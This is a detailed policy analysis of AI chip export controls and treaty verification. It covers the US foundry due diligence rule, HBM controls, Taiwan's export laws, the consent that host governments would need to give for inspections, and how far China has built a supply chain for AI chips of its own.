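The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), better known as the foundry due diligence rule, begins with the reasons the earlier checks had failed. Since October 2023, the bureau had told foundries to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance threshold, and a foundry that ships bare dies doesn't see the memory. Customers' contracts could also stop a foundry from analysing the design file, and even with the file it can be hard to work out how fast a chip will be.

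The bureau therefore looked for facts that a foundry could establish without trusting the customer. The foundry always knows the process node, and it can confirm the number of transistors with the company that packages the chip. Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is an AI chip for data centres. It then needs a licence to send the chip to or within any country, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

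- The bureau has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted destinations, and attests that it contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on the bureau's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For chips without HBM the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

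The foundry estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of the process, then adding up the dies in the package. At 7 nm the density is about 90 million transistors per mm², so a die reaches the limit at about 330 mm². Huawei's die is about 670 mm² and has twice as many transistors as the limit allows. TSMC would have needed a licence to ship it to Sophgo even if it believed Sophgo's story.

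The lists favour companies that the US government already knows. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Tesla, and the list of packaging companies had 24, including TSMC, Samsung, ASE and Amkor. An authorised designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and no parent company in China or another restricted destination. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes on to the bureau.

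The part of the rule most like production monitoring is the foundry's quarterly report on authorised designers, which must list each controlled product, its designer and the quantity sold. The bureau put this duty on foundries because very few of them can make such chips, and treaty proposals use the same reasoning. But the reports cover only authorised designers, so they leave out Nvidia and the other approved companies, which design nearly all the world's AI chips. That exemption makes sense for catching front companies, but a register of AI chips would need to include the exempt companies' chips.

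### Eighteen months of doubt

The worldwide licence requirement had a weak legal basis. The foundry rule took it from the AI Diffusion Rule, a regulation issued the same week that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many AI chips most of them could buy. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it became unclear whether the requirement still applied. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* describes the announcement as covering the foundry rule itself. In April 2026, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule that gave designers more time, until 31 December, to apply for approval, which suggests that it did not read the announcement that way.

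Around the end of May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese companies in third countries, such as Malaysia, need licences to buy advanced American chips. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, then wrote to its head, Jeffrey Kessler, to ask for clarity about a remaining gap. A subsidiary might order a custom chip from a foundry like TSMC instead of buying one from Nvidia, according to 24tv.ua's *США хотят перекрыть лазейку Китая к ИИ-чипам через TSMC*, which relayed a Reuters report.

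John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, made a similar point in his own letter, arguing that it was unclear whether TSMC could legally ship bare advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without the rule's checks. He proposed that the bureau either issue guidance confirming that the requirement applies worldwide or repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and write the requirement into another part of the regulations. Tom's Hardware reports that he also believed foundries had generally complied anyway. Outsiders have no good way to check this because the foundries report to the bureau.

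The bureau took the second course. Its new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and requires a licence for controlled chips, whatever their destination, if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also stops many designers from relying on an attestation by the foundry or packaging company. The table shows the change.

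| Designer | January 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On the approved list | Presumption lifted | Presumption lifted |
| Authorised (Taiwan and mostly allied countries) | Presumption lifted, with quarterly reports | Presumption lifted, with quarterly reports |
| In, or owned from, China and other listed countries | Licence, unless the foundry or packager attests that the chip is small | Licence, even for a small chip |
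| Elsewhere | Licence, unless the foundry or packager attests that the chip is small | Same as before |

The third row also includes Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers can't become authorised either, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

The change quickly affected ordinary chips. It closed a route by which Chinese designers had received advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung through independent packaging companies, without a direct American licence. The Financial Times reported that both manufacturers suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers, including phone chips, while they applied for licences (summarised in Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China*, 2026). Samsung's customers included Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the Chinese search company Baidu. Nikkei Asia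 reported that TSMC had also held shipments to designers outside China, but TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes a source who complained that the rule covers phone processors and chips for self-driving cars. The broad presumption had existed since January 2025, but it caused less trouble while an attestation could lift it. Inspectors who presumed that every large die was an AI chip until its owner showed otherwise would face the same problem. The presumption is easy to apply, but how much trouble it causes depends on how fast somebody can clear the harmless chips.

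The November rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing, the capacity of about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. Exporters therefore have to ask about a data centre's customers as well as their own.

### Memory and a month's notice

HBM was different because nobody had to disguise it. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security released *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), which added HBM to the controlled goods. The rule covers memory that can move more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. An HBM2E stack, the generation used in Huawei's chips, reaches nearly 4, while ordinary memory chips stay well below 2. A memory maker can therefore tell whether a product needs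 a licence without knowing anything about the customer.

Companies had until 31 December to comply, and Chinese buyers used the time to buy. SemiAnalysis's figure for December is 7 million Samsung stacks. Epoch AI repeats it in the announcement of its components explorer and values the stacks at about $1.4 billion, but cites no source, so its figure doesn't independently confirm SemiAnalysis's.

The number is high but possible. Epoch's market figures and Samsung's share of about 40% suggest that Samsung earned about $2.9 billion from all its HBM in that quarter, or a little under $1 billion a month. Shipments worth $1.4 billion to China in December would exceed its normal monthly sales worldwide, so Samsung would have needed to draw on stock or delay other customers' orders. It may well have had stock, since Nvidia had not yet accepted its newest HBM.

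SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 11.4 million HBM stacks to China in total before the controls, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. If the December estimate is right, about 60% of them were shipped in the final month before the controls.

The memory stockpile is about the right size for the dies. A 910C takes eight stacks, so 11.4 million stacks could supply about 1.4 million chips, and 2.9 million dies make about the same number. The match is partly luck, because some of the memory went to other Chinese designers. But it suggests a check that nobody was making. An inspector who knew only how much HBM was going to China could have asked where the logic dies to go with it were coming from. This would have been harder before TechInsights' discovery, because most of the memory seems to have left Samsung after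 it.

The stockpiles kept Huawei going long after TSMC stopped shipping in 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the rest were 910Bs, that year's output needed nearly 1.5 million dies. The Decoder, covering the same analysis in *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, reported that the TSMC dies would probably last another nine months, until about the middle of 2026.

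Treaty negotiations would give much more than a month's warning. A government that expected a cap on AI chips could buy dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks during the talks and assemble them afterwards. The opening declaration would therefore have to list loose dies and HBM stacks as well as finished chips, which would be hard to check because the stacks are so small. At 11 by 11 mm each, 7 million stacks laid flat would cover about 850 m², and in stacked trays they would fit in a few shipping containers.

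After the deadline, the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seem to have worked fairly well. Wccftech's *China's AI Accelerator Industry Is Nothing Without Access to Foreign HBM* reported that some stacks might still arrive through grey channels but that the flow had fallen sharply. Epoch AI calls HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, while China's foundries can now make a growing share of the logic dies. Part of the drop may be due to the worldwide HBM shortage, but it probably helped that HBM is easy to recognise and few companies sell it.

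### Taiwan's own laws

The US can threaten TSMC with fines, but it can't send police to a Taiwanese warehouse. In June 2025 Taiwan began requiring export permits for sales to Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, according to PhoneArena's *Taiwan bans chip exports to Huawei and SMIC*. This requirement would not have stopped Sophgo's orders, because Huawei's name was not on them.

Taiwan still does not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. Officials warn sellers that they may be breaking American rules, and prosecutors have to look for another local law that a smuggler has broken. US officials allege that Nvidia hardware worth billions of dollars has reached China in the past few years.

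Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in a Bloomberg interview on 12 October 2026 that the government planned to add AI servers and cutting-edge semiconductors to its list of controlled goods (The Straits Times, *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, 2026). Shipping restricted AI hardware to China would then become a criminal offence under the Foreign Trade Act. Kung linked the plan to commitments in a trade deal that Taiwan signed with the US earlier in the year, but he declined to say when the new controls would take effect.

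Taiwan matters more to a treaty than any other location because of TSMC. Its government is planning a law against smuggling AI chips, but only after four years of American controls and a trade deal. An agreement that relied on Taiwanese prosecutors to deal with missing chips would need that law from the start.

### Knowing the customer and counting the product

One weakness of checks on customers is that a new company is cheap to set up. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends tools that search corporate records for hidden owners, and expects them to work well as a screen before a sale. They can't show what a customer does with the chips afterwards. The bureau is short of money and works with outdated technology, so Avellar suggests that exporters or accredited auditors could do much of the checking. A check can be worth having even if a determined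 cheat can evade it, because it makes cheating more expensive.

Counting products avoids having to identify the buyer, but someone has to decide which products count. This was easy for HBM. It was hard for Sophgo's dies until the foundry rule judged chips by process node and die area, which a customer can't misstate to the manufacturer, instead of by performance. However, an approved designer can still lift the presumption that its chip is restricted just by stating that it isn't.

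Chipmaking machines are even easier to track. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that controls can work on this equipment, whereas factories make chips by the million and smugglers can hide them.

The closest American attempt to cap the number of chips exported is a January 2026 rule that lets Nvidia apply for licences to sell its H200 to China. Its main limit is that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers (Federal Register, 2026). An independent US laboratory must test the chips first, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that the laboratory may test just a sample from each batch. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the limit would allow just under a million H200s, which implies about two million shipped to American customers.

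The limit should be fairly easy to check, because one company sells all the chips and every licensed one passes through the US. The licences also require buyers to screen their users and keep unauthorised people from renting the chips remotely, but Tang and Tran expect this to be very difficult to verify inside China, where buyers can pass chips on after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. American officials could accurately count the H200s that entered China and still not know which data centres they were in.

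## Whose consent would inspections need?

Unlike American export controls, a treaty would involve inspecting plants in several countries, and each host government could refuse to let inspectors in.

The table lists the six governments that matter most. The last two columns are guesses based on how each has behaved in similar disputes.

| Host | What is there | What it could allow | What it might refuse | What it might want in return |
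|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most advanced logic, nearly all CoWoS packaging | Inspectors at TSMC's plants | Anyone who answers to Beijing | Security guarantees and a recognised role |
| South Korea | Most HBM, Samsung's logic | Counts of HBM stacks as they leave | Access to memory process data | Secure American licences for its companies' fabs in China |
| Netherlands | ASML | Sales and service records for EUV machines | Technical details of the machines | The same duties for American and Japanese toolmakers |
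| Japan | Micron's HBM plant, many chipmaking materials | Counts at the plant, records of material sales | Suppliers' formulas | Protection from Chinese retaliation |
| United States | TSMC's Arizona plant, Intel, most AI chip designers | Designers' order records, exits of commercial fabs | Plants that do defence work | Equal access in China |
| China | Its own fabs and memory makers | Inspectors at those plants | Sites with military links | An end to chip export controls |

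Ireland, where Intel has a fab, and Germany, where Zeiss and Trumpf make parts for ASML, would need to agree too.

There are so few sites that a few hundred inspectors might be enough, but this also means that one host's refusal could leave a gap that no other country can fill. If Taiwan refused, inspectors would lose access to nearly all the packaging lines, which are the best place to recognise an AI chip. If South Korea refused, they would lose access to the two companies that hold 83% of the HBM market, and so to most of the records that could expose hidden packaging. A Dutch refusal would matter less, because inspectors could count ASML's machines in the fabs that use them, although they would not know how many to look for.

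Some of these governments have already used their position in the supply chain. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. The same year, the Dutch government held up a licence for ASML to send an EUV machine to China. South Korea has also protected factory records. In 2018 its trade ministry ruled that Samsung's reports on working conditions in its chip plants contained "national core technology", which helped the company withhold them from former workers seeking evidence for compensation claims.

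*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that a coalition led by the US and China would attract nearly every other state by offering access to AI infrastructure and, if that failed, imposing sanctions. That seems plausible for countries that buy chips but less so for countries that make them, because sanctions on Taiwan or the Netherlands would cut off the coalition's own supply.

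Hosts would probably also insist on equal treatment. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and Italy worried that nuclear inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, since the nuclear powers' plants were exempt. The US and Britain offered to open their civil plants as well. In 1971 IAEA members discussed an Australian compromise that would limit full inspections in those two countries to plants with advanced designs or commercially sensitive work. South Korea and Taiwan could likewise ask inspectors to treat Intel's fabs the same way as Samsung's and TSMC's.

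### Taiwan and the nuclear precedent

China claims Taiwan and objects when Taiwan joins international bodies as a state. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013) listed Taiwan as outside the United Nations, the IAEA and the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, but it also listed two IAEA safeguards agreements that cover Taiwan. MIRI's draft proposes one of these, an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA, as a model for chips. Taiwan would declare itself bound by the AI treaty without joining it, and would accept both routine inspections and challenge inspections, which other parties request when they suspect a violation.

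The nuclear arrangement grew out of a 1955 deal in which the US agreed to help Taiwan develop civil nuclear power. American officials checked the material until the three-way agreement passed that job to the IAEA. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission dates the agreement to 1964, but the IAEA's *Texte d'un accord de transfert de garanties prevues dans un accord bilateral* (1972), a correction to the French text, gives 6 December 1971. The 1964 date is probably that of an earlier agreement.

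The timing was lucky, because the UN had given China's seat to Beijing six weeks before the signing and the IAEA's board recognised Beijing three days after it. Taiwan lost its membership, but the inspections went on. In 1998 Taiwan exchanged letters with the agency accepting the stronger measures of the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission points out that most IAEA members took longer to accept them.

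MIRI's draft describes Taiwan as following the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without having signed it, but the government in Taipei signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, as the Republic of China. The IAEA still recognised that government at the time. Beijing therefore only had to tolerate an existing arrangement, whereas it would have to accept a new one for chips.

The lack of diplomatic recognition is probably the easier part to solve. The current US–Taiwan nuclear cooperation agreement is between two representative offices, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and its Taiwanese counterpart, TECRO, which act for "the authorities they represent". Beijing has also accepted Taiwan in some trade bodies under other names. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" in 2002, weeks after China.

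A greater obstacle is who would control the inspectors. China has one of 35 votes on the IAEA's board, but MIRI's draft starts with a council of only two members, the US and China. The council must agree on the head of the technical body, and either member can veto that body's decisions. Taiwan would therefore be opening TSMC to an organisation whose decisions Beijing could block, without having a seat of its own. The US would also be negotiating with Beijing about Taiwan's most valuable company. That would be awkward because, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, Washington said in its "Six Assurances" of 1982 that it would not mediate between Taipei and Beijing.

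Another problem is that the draft's first article allows only parties to the treaty to own or operate AI chips, or manufacturing capabilities, that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Read literally, the article would shut down TSMC's AI lines unless the treaty made an exception for Taiwan.

Taiwan also had more reason to accept nuclear inspections, because they were a condition of getting the foreign reactors and fuel it needed. With chips, Taiwan is the supplier. The US still has plenty of leverage, since TSMC depends on American customers and tools and Taiwan depends on American weapons, but Washington would have to use that leverage to get inspections accepted.

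Taiwan's nuclear record suggests that this leverage mattered more than the inspections. Defense One (2020) called Taiwan a top performer on non-proliferation, but noted that it had run a nuclear weapons programme until 1988, when it was one to two years from a bomb. IAEA inspectors were visiting Taiwan for much of that time. The programme ended under American pressure after a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer, who had been informing the CIA, defected.

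A three-way agreement could probably work for chips if the inspectors came from neither China nor the United States. Under IAEA rules a state can object to individual inspectors, and Taiwan would want the same right. Beijing would receive the results without entering the plants. Inspectors could make the results more credible by comparing them with data on HBM shipments from South Korea and Japan, which doesn't come from Taiwan.

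### Why Beijing and Washington might say no

Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness needed to prove compliance makes a state feel less safe. They consider this trade-off the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine.

China would have good reason to distrust a count of other countries' factories. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and ASML already follow American export rules, and a register of who bought which chip would be very useful to the officials who enforce them. Spying is another reason, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US intelligence had worked under cover of the UN weapons inspections in Iraq. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. An American tracking device on a chip would probably meet the same suspicion.

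Beijing could ask for its own inspectors at the plant gates, as Moscow had in Utah under the INF Treaty, but that is the arrangement Taipei would be least likely to accept. Still, monitoring would benefit China by showing it how quickly American companies, which own most of the world's AI computing power, are adding more.

China also has less experience of intrusive visits. According to Hiroshima for Peace, China's Additional Protocol with the IAEA does not provide for complementary access, which lets inspectors look beyond the usual declared locations. The US was the first nuclear-armed state to host such a visit.

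Yet the US has been wary of inspections that affect its industry. The 1998 law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. In 2001 the US rejected a draft inspection protocol for biological weapons, partly because it might expose confidential business information. Similar concerns could apply to Intel, which has a contract worth up to $3 billion to make chips for the Defense Department and is about a tenth government-owned. Politics is another obstacle, as Trump has declared that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

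### What the new AI dialogue covers

The US and China began a formal dialogue on AI in autumn 2026, but the aims officials have described do not include counting chips. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Those controls are the issue Beijing has pushed most consistently to reopen. After Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

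Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent's description of the agenda in November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that the written statements released after the talks did not include the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

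Chips came up only as something to restrict. Bessent said that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American controls. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US was due to expire later in the month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The dialogue could still help indirectly. Under MIRI's draft, countries would reach the treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency, and a working channel for incidents would be a small first step.

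### What the companies would want

Chipmakers depend on keeping orders secret because their customers compete with each other. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and each would worry about a register that showed outsiders its order volumes. Sealed records and inspections limited to factory exits would ease this worry, though customers would have to trust the inspectors as well as TSMC.

In September 2021, during the global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked chipmakers for data on their stocks, their orders and the main customers for each product. TSMC responded but said it had disclosed no customer-specific data. Samsung and SK Hynix also withheld details about their clients. The request was voluntary, came from a friendly government and covered less than a treaty would.

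After the Sophgo case, TSMC also wrote in its annual report for 2024 that its role as a foundry limited what it knew about the final use and users of its chips. This is a fair defence against liability, and also a reason for somebody else to do the monitoring. A company at risk of a large fine might welcome inspectors if their approval protected it from prosecution.

Nvidia has mostly resisted controls built into the chip. In 2025 US lawmakers proposed a bill that would require exported AI chips to verify their location. That August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that its chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, because these would give hackers a way in. By December Nvidia had built software that could show customers where their chips were, but installing it was optional. Nvidia seems to object to compulsory controls more than to tracking itself. ASML, which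 makes chipmaking machines, has similar interests. Peter Wennink, its former chief executive, complained in 2024 that ideology, not facts, was driving the debate over export controls.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American trade group, criticised the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 because the government had rushed it out without meaningful industry input. Under a treaty, disruption would be a bigger complaint. A week-long halt across TSMC would cost about $3 billion at its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the draft's rule that a plant must stop until tracking works would frighten its shareholders.

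Industries have accepted inspections when the alternative was worse. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s, partly because they would have lost export business if the US had stayed out. Drug companies had no such incentive to support the biological weapons protocol, and they lobbied against parts of it. Chip companies might support a treaty if they could not keep selling abroad unless their governments joined it.

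### If there is a war over Taiwan

The most serious objection to relying on a concentrated supply chain is that a war or blockade could stop both AI chip production and the monitoring of it. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and in 2025 stored only about eleven days' worth of natural gas, so a blockade could stop TSMC's fabs without damaging them.

Monitoring could fail even sooner, because governments withdraw inspectors when fighting seems likely. After Israel and the US bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation and the IAEA's inspectors left. The agency then lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium it had previously been able to verify, and chips would be easier to move than uranium.

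An attacker who captured the plants would also capture the chips inside them. If the 130,000 wafers' worth of chips in progress in late 2025 had all been B300s and all in Taiwan, there would have been nearly 1.9 million of them, equivalent to about 4.3 million H100s. The attacker would get fewer usable chips than that, because many would be unfinished and some of the testing happens elsewhere.

One reply is that captured fabs would soon stop working, because they need materials from Japan and spare parts and engineers from ASML. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, argued this in 2022, saying that nobody could control the company by force. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the EUV machines remotely. A captured plant is therefore unlikely to become a long-term source of unmonitored chips, but the existing stock of chips would remain.

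Another reply is that a treaty between the US and China would probably not survive a war between them, so monitoring only has to work until then. This is partly right, but the register would still help afterwards, because each side would know roughly how many chips the other had on the day the inspectors left. It would become less useful as chips moved or broke, or as the two sides built new ones elsewhere.

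Moving production to the US would reduce the exposure, but many Taiwanese see the world's dependence on TSMC as protection against an attack. A treaty that capped AI chip production would weaken that protection too. Taipei might therefore treat a cap as a threat to its security and ask Washington for a firmer promise of defence in return. Beijing would be very unlikely to accept such a promise in the same deal.

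## How far has China built a supply chain of its own?

At least one Chinese company works on every step of making an AI chip. Their abilities are harder to judge because they publish little about their advanced products. The table sorts the main evidence, as of late November 2026, by source.

| Step | Companies' own figures | Unnamed sources | Analysts' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | SMIC had record revenue, with no figure for 7 nm-class chips | Under 20,000 advanced wafers a month in all of China | Nearly 50,000 a month at SMIC alone |
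| HBM | CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project | CXMT is starting HBM3E production at yields of 20–30% | 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at CXMT by the end of 2026 |
| Packaging | No figures for AI chips | A plant for packaging HBM is due in Shanghai by the end of 2026 | About 80% of Huawei's AI packages work (an assumption) |
| EUV machines | A startup claims a 15 W light source | A prototype in Shenzhen has made no working chips | No Chinese machine in use until after 2030 |
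| Huawei's AI chips | A roadmap of future models | 1.5 million chips in 2026 | 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s |

### Logic without EUV

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7 nm-class logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, from August 2026. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion, 90.8% of it from China. These company-wide figures are a poor guide to SMIC's production of AI processors. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, attributed second-quarter growth mostly to other parts for AI data centres, such as power-management chips. SMIC shipped the equivalent of about 430,000 full-size wafers a month in that quarter. If 20,000 of those came from its 7 nm-class lines, doubling that number would raise the total by less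 than 5%.

Teardowns give better evidence of what SMIC can make. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3. The transistors were denser than before, but the chip was much less efficient than foreign rivals. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per mm², half the density of the TSMC process used for Rubin, and expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser.

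SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers with DUV light, which reaches a half-pitch of about 43 nm in one exposure. Multi-patterning gets around that limit, and the simpler of its two main forms splits a pattern between two masks so that neighbouring lines never share an exposure. The fab prints and etches half the lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the other half in the gaps. The second exposure has to land within a few nanometres of the right place, or some gaps come out too narrow.

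The other way, self-aligned patterning, avoids most of that alignment problem. The fab prints temporary lines, deposits a thin film on their sides, and then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, which serve as a stencil with half the original spacing. Doing this twice gives four walls for every printed line, so a spacing of 43 nm shrinks to about 21 nm and then about 11 nm. The method works in volume. The memory maker CXMT says it reaches 11.95 nm with quadruple patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. But the walls run in parallel lines, so the fab needs more exposures to cut them wherever the circuit has a gap.

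SMIC doesn't publish how many extra steps this takes, so this example uses invented but reasonable numbers. Suppose a process with 20 EUV exposures needs three DUV exposures to replace each one, or 60 in all.

- **Time:** at a rule of thumb of one day per exposure, with its coating, etching and cleaning, the 40 extra exposures add more than a month to a wafer's stay in the fab.
- **Yield:** if each extra exposure spoils 0.5% of the dies, 40 of them spoil 18%.
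- **Output:** a DUV machine that prints 300 wafers an hour, running at half speed on average, can do these layers for about 22,000 wafers a year. An EUV machine manages about 50,000.

At that rate, patterning these layers on 100,000 wafers a month would take about 55 DUV machines. Chipmakers buy hundreds of DUV machines a year, so a shortage of lithography machines probably won't keep China from making more 7 nm-class wafers. Poor yield is likely to be a bigger problem.

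Press reports of SMIC's 7 nm yield rest on unnamed sources and disagree. For the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, Reuters reported a yield of about 20% in November 2024, and the Financial Times reported close to 40% in February 2025. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026) later repeated a rumour of 30% for an unspecified chip. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical case in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies are good. In a simple yield model, that implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, 18% of dies the size of the 910C's (about 665 mm²) would work, close to the Reuters figure, compared with 35% of the roughly 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason. A wafer would then supply about 25 Ascend 950s, each equivalent to half an H100, for a total of about 12 H100-equivalents. A TSMC wafer of dies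 for Nvidia's B300 supplies about 45 H100-equivalents.

Estimates of China's capacity for advanced chips vary widely. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC alone to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. In February 2026 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing unnamed sources, put the figure for the whole country below 20,000 (Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026)). One figure may be for installed machines and the other for actual output. Nikkei's sources also described a goal of 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. The 2030 goal is hard to treat as a forecast, since the whole world made about 320,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and 5 nm in 2025.

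Some of the growth should come from outside SMIC. Huali, part of China's second-largest foundry group, Hua Hong, was preparing a 7 nm line in Shanghai and planned to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to CNews' *Китайский гигант микроэлектроники запускает выпуск ИИ-чипов на новом техпроцессе* (2026), which relays a Reuters report based on four unnamed sources. Three of them said Huawei was helping. Huawei also has its own network of fabs, which Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in the SemiAnalysis report *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, estimated would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. In 2025 SemiAnalysis thought these plants might match SMIC's capacity within a year, according to The Decoder. Tom's Hardware still called SMIC the only domestic source of advanced chips in August 2026, so the forecast was probably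 too early.

### Is logic or memory the bottleneck?

Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, a commentary in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, argue that SMIC's limited capacity is holding back Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI instead attributes the constraint to high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

A rough count of wafers shows how both could be right. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 of the older 910Cs in 2026. At the yields above, the 950s need about 3,600 wafers a month. The 910Cs need up to 5,100 more, depending on how many of the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo are left. If Huawei also sells 40 million phones with SMIC processors, which is a guess, those processors would need another 10,000. Huawei alone would use 14,000 to 19,000 wafers a month before packaging losses.

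If China has under 20,000, almost nothing is left for the other designers, but if SMIC has 50,000, logic is plentiful and only memory is scarce. Huawei gave up HBM-class bandwidth in half of its planned AI chips for 2026, which suggests that memory is the constraint, at least for Huawei.

### Who makes China's HBM?

CXMT, or ChangXin Memory Technologies, is China's largest DRAM maker. It runs three fabs of about 100,000 wafers a month each and reported a net profit of ¥132 billion ($19.6 billion) for the first nine months of 2026. It doesn't mention HBM in the prospectus for its July stock-market listing, so the evidence on its HBM comes from other sources.

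In April 2026, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT had repeatedly delayed HBM3 and was still ordering materials in sample quantities. An industry source doubted that mass production would start within the year. By August, CXMT had reportedly started risk production, an early run before a process is fully qualified, of the next generation, HBM3E. The chip designers Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Either CXMT put its effort into the newer product or one of these reports is wrong.

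*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) puts CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%. That range may mix the yield for making the dies with the overall yield after stacking. *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), from HardverFokusz.hu, a small Hungarian site relaying Reuters, gives 30% for making the dies and 70% for stacking them, which multiply to 21%. Tom's Hardware puts SK Hynix's yield at about 70% and says CXMT's samples performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3.

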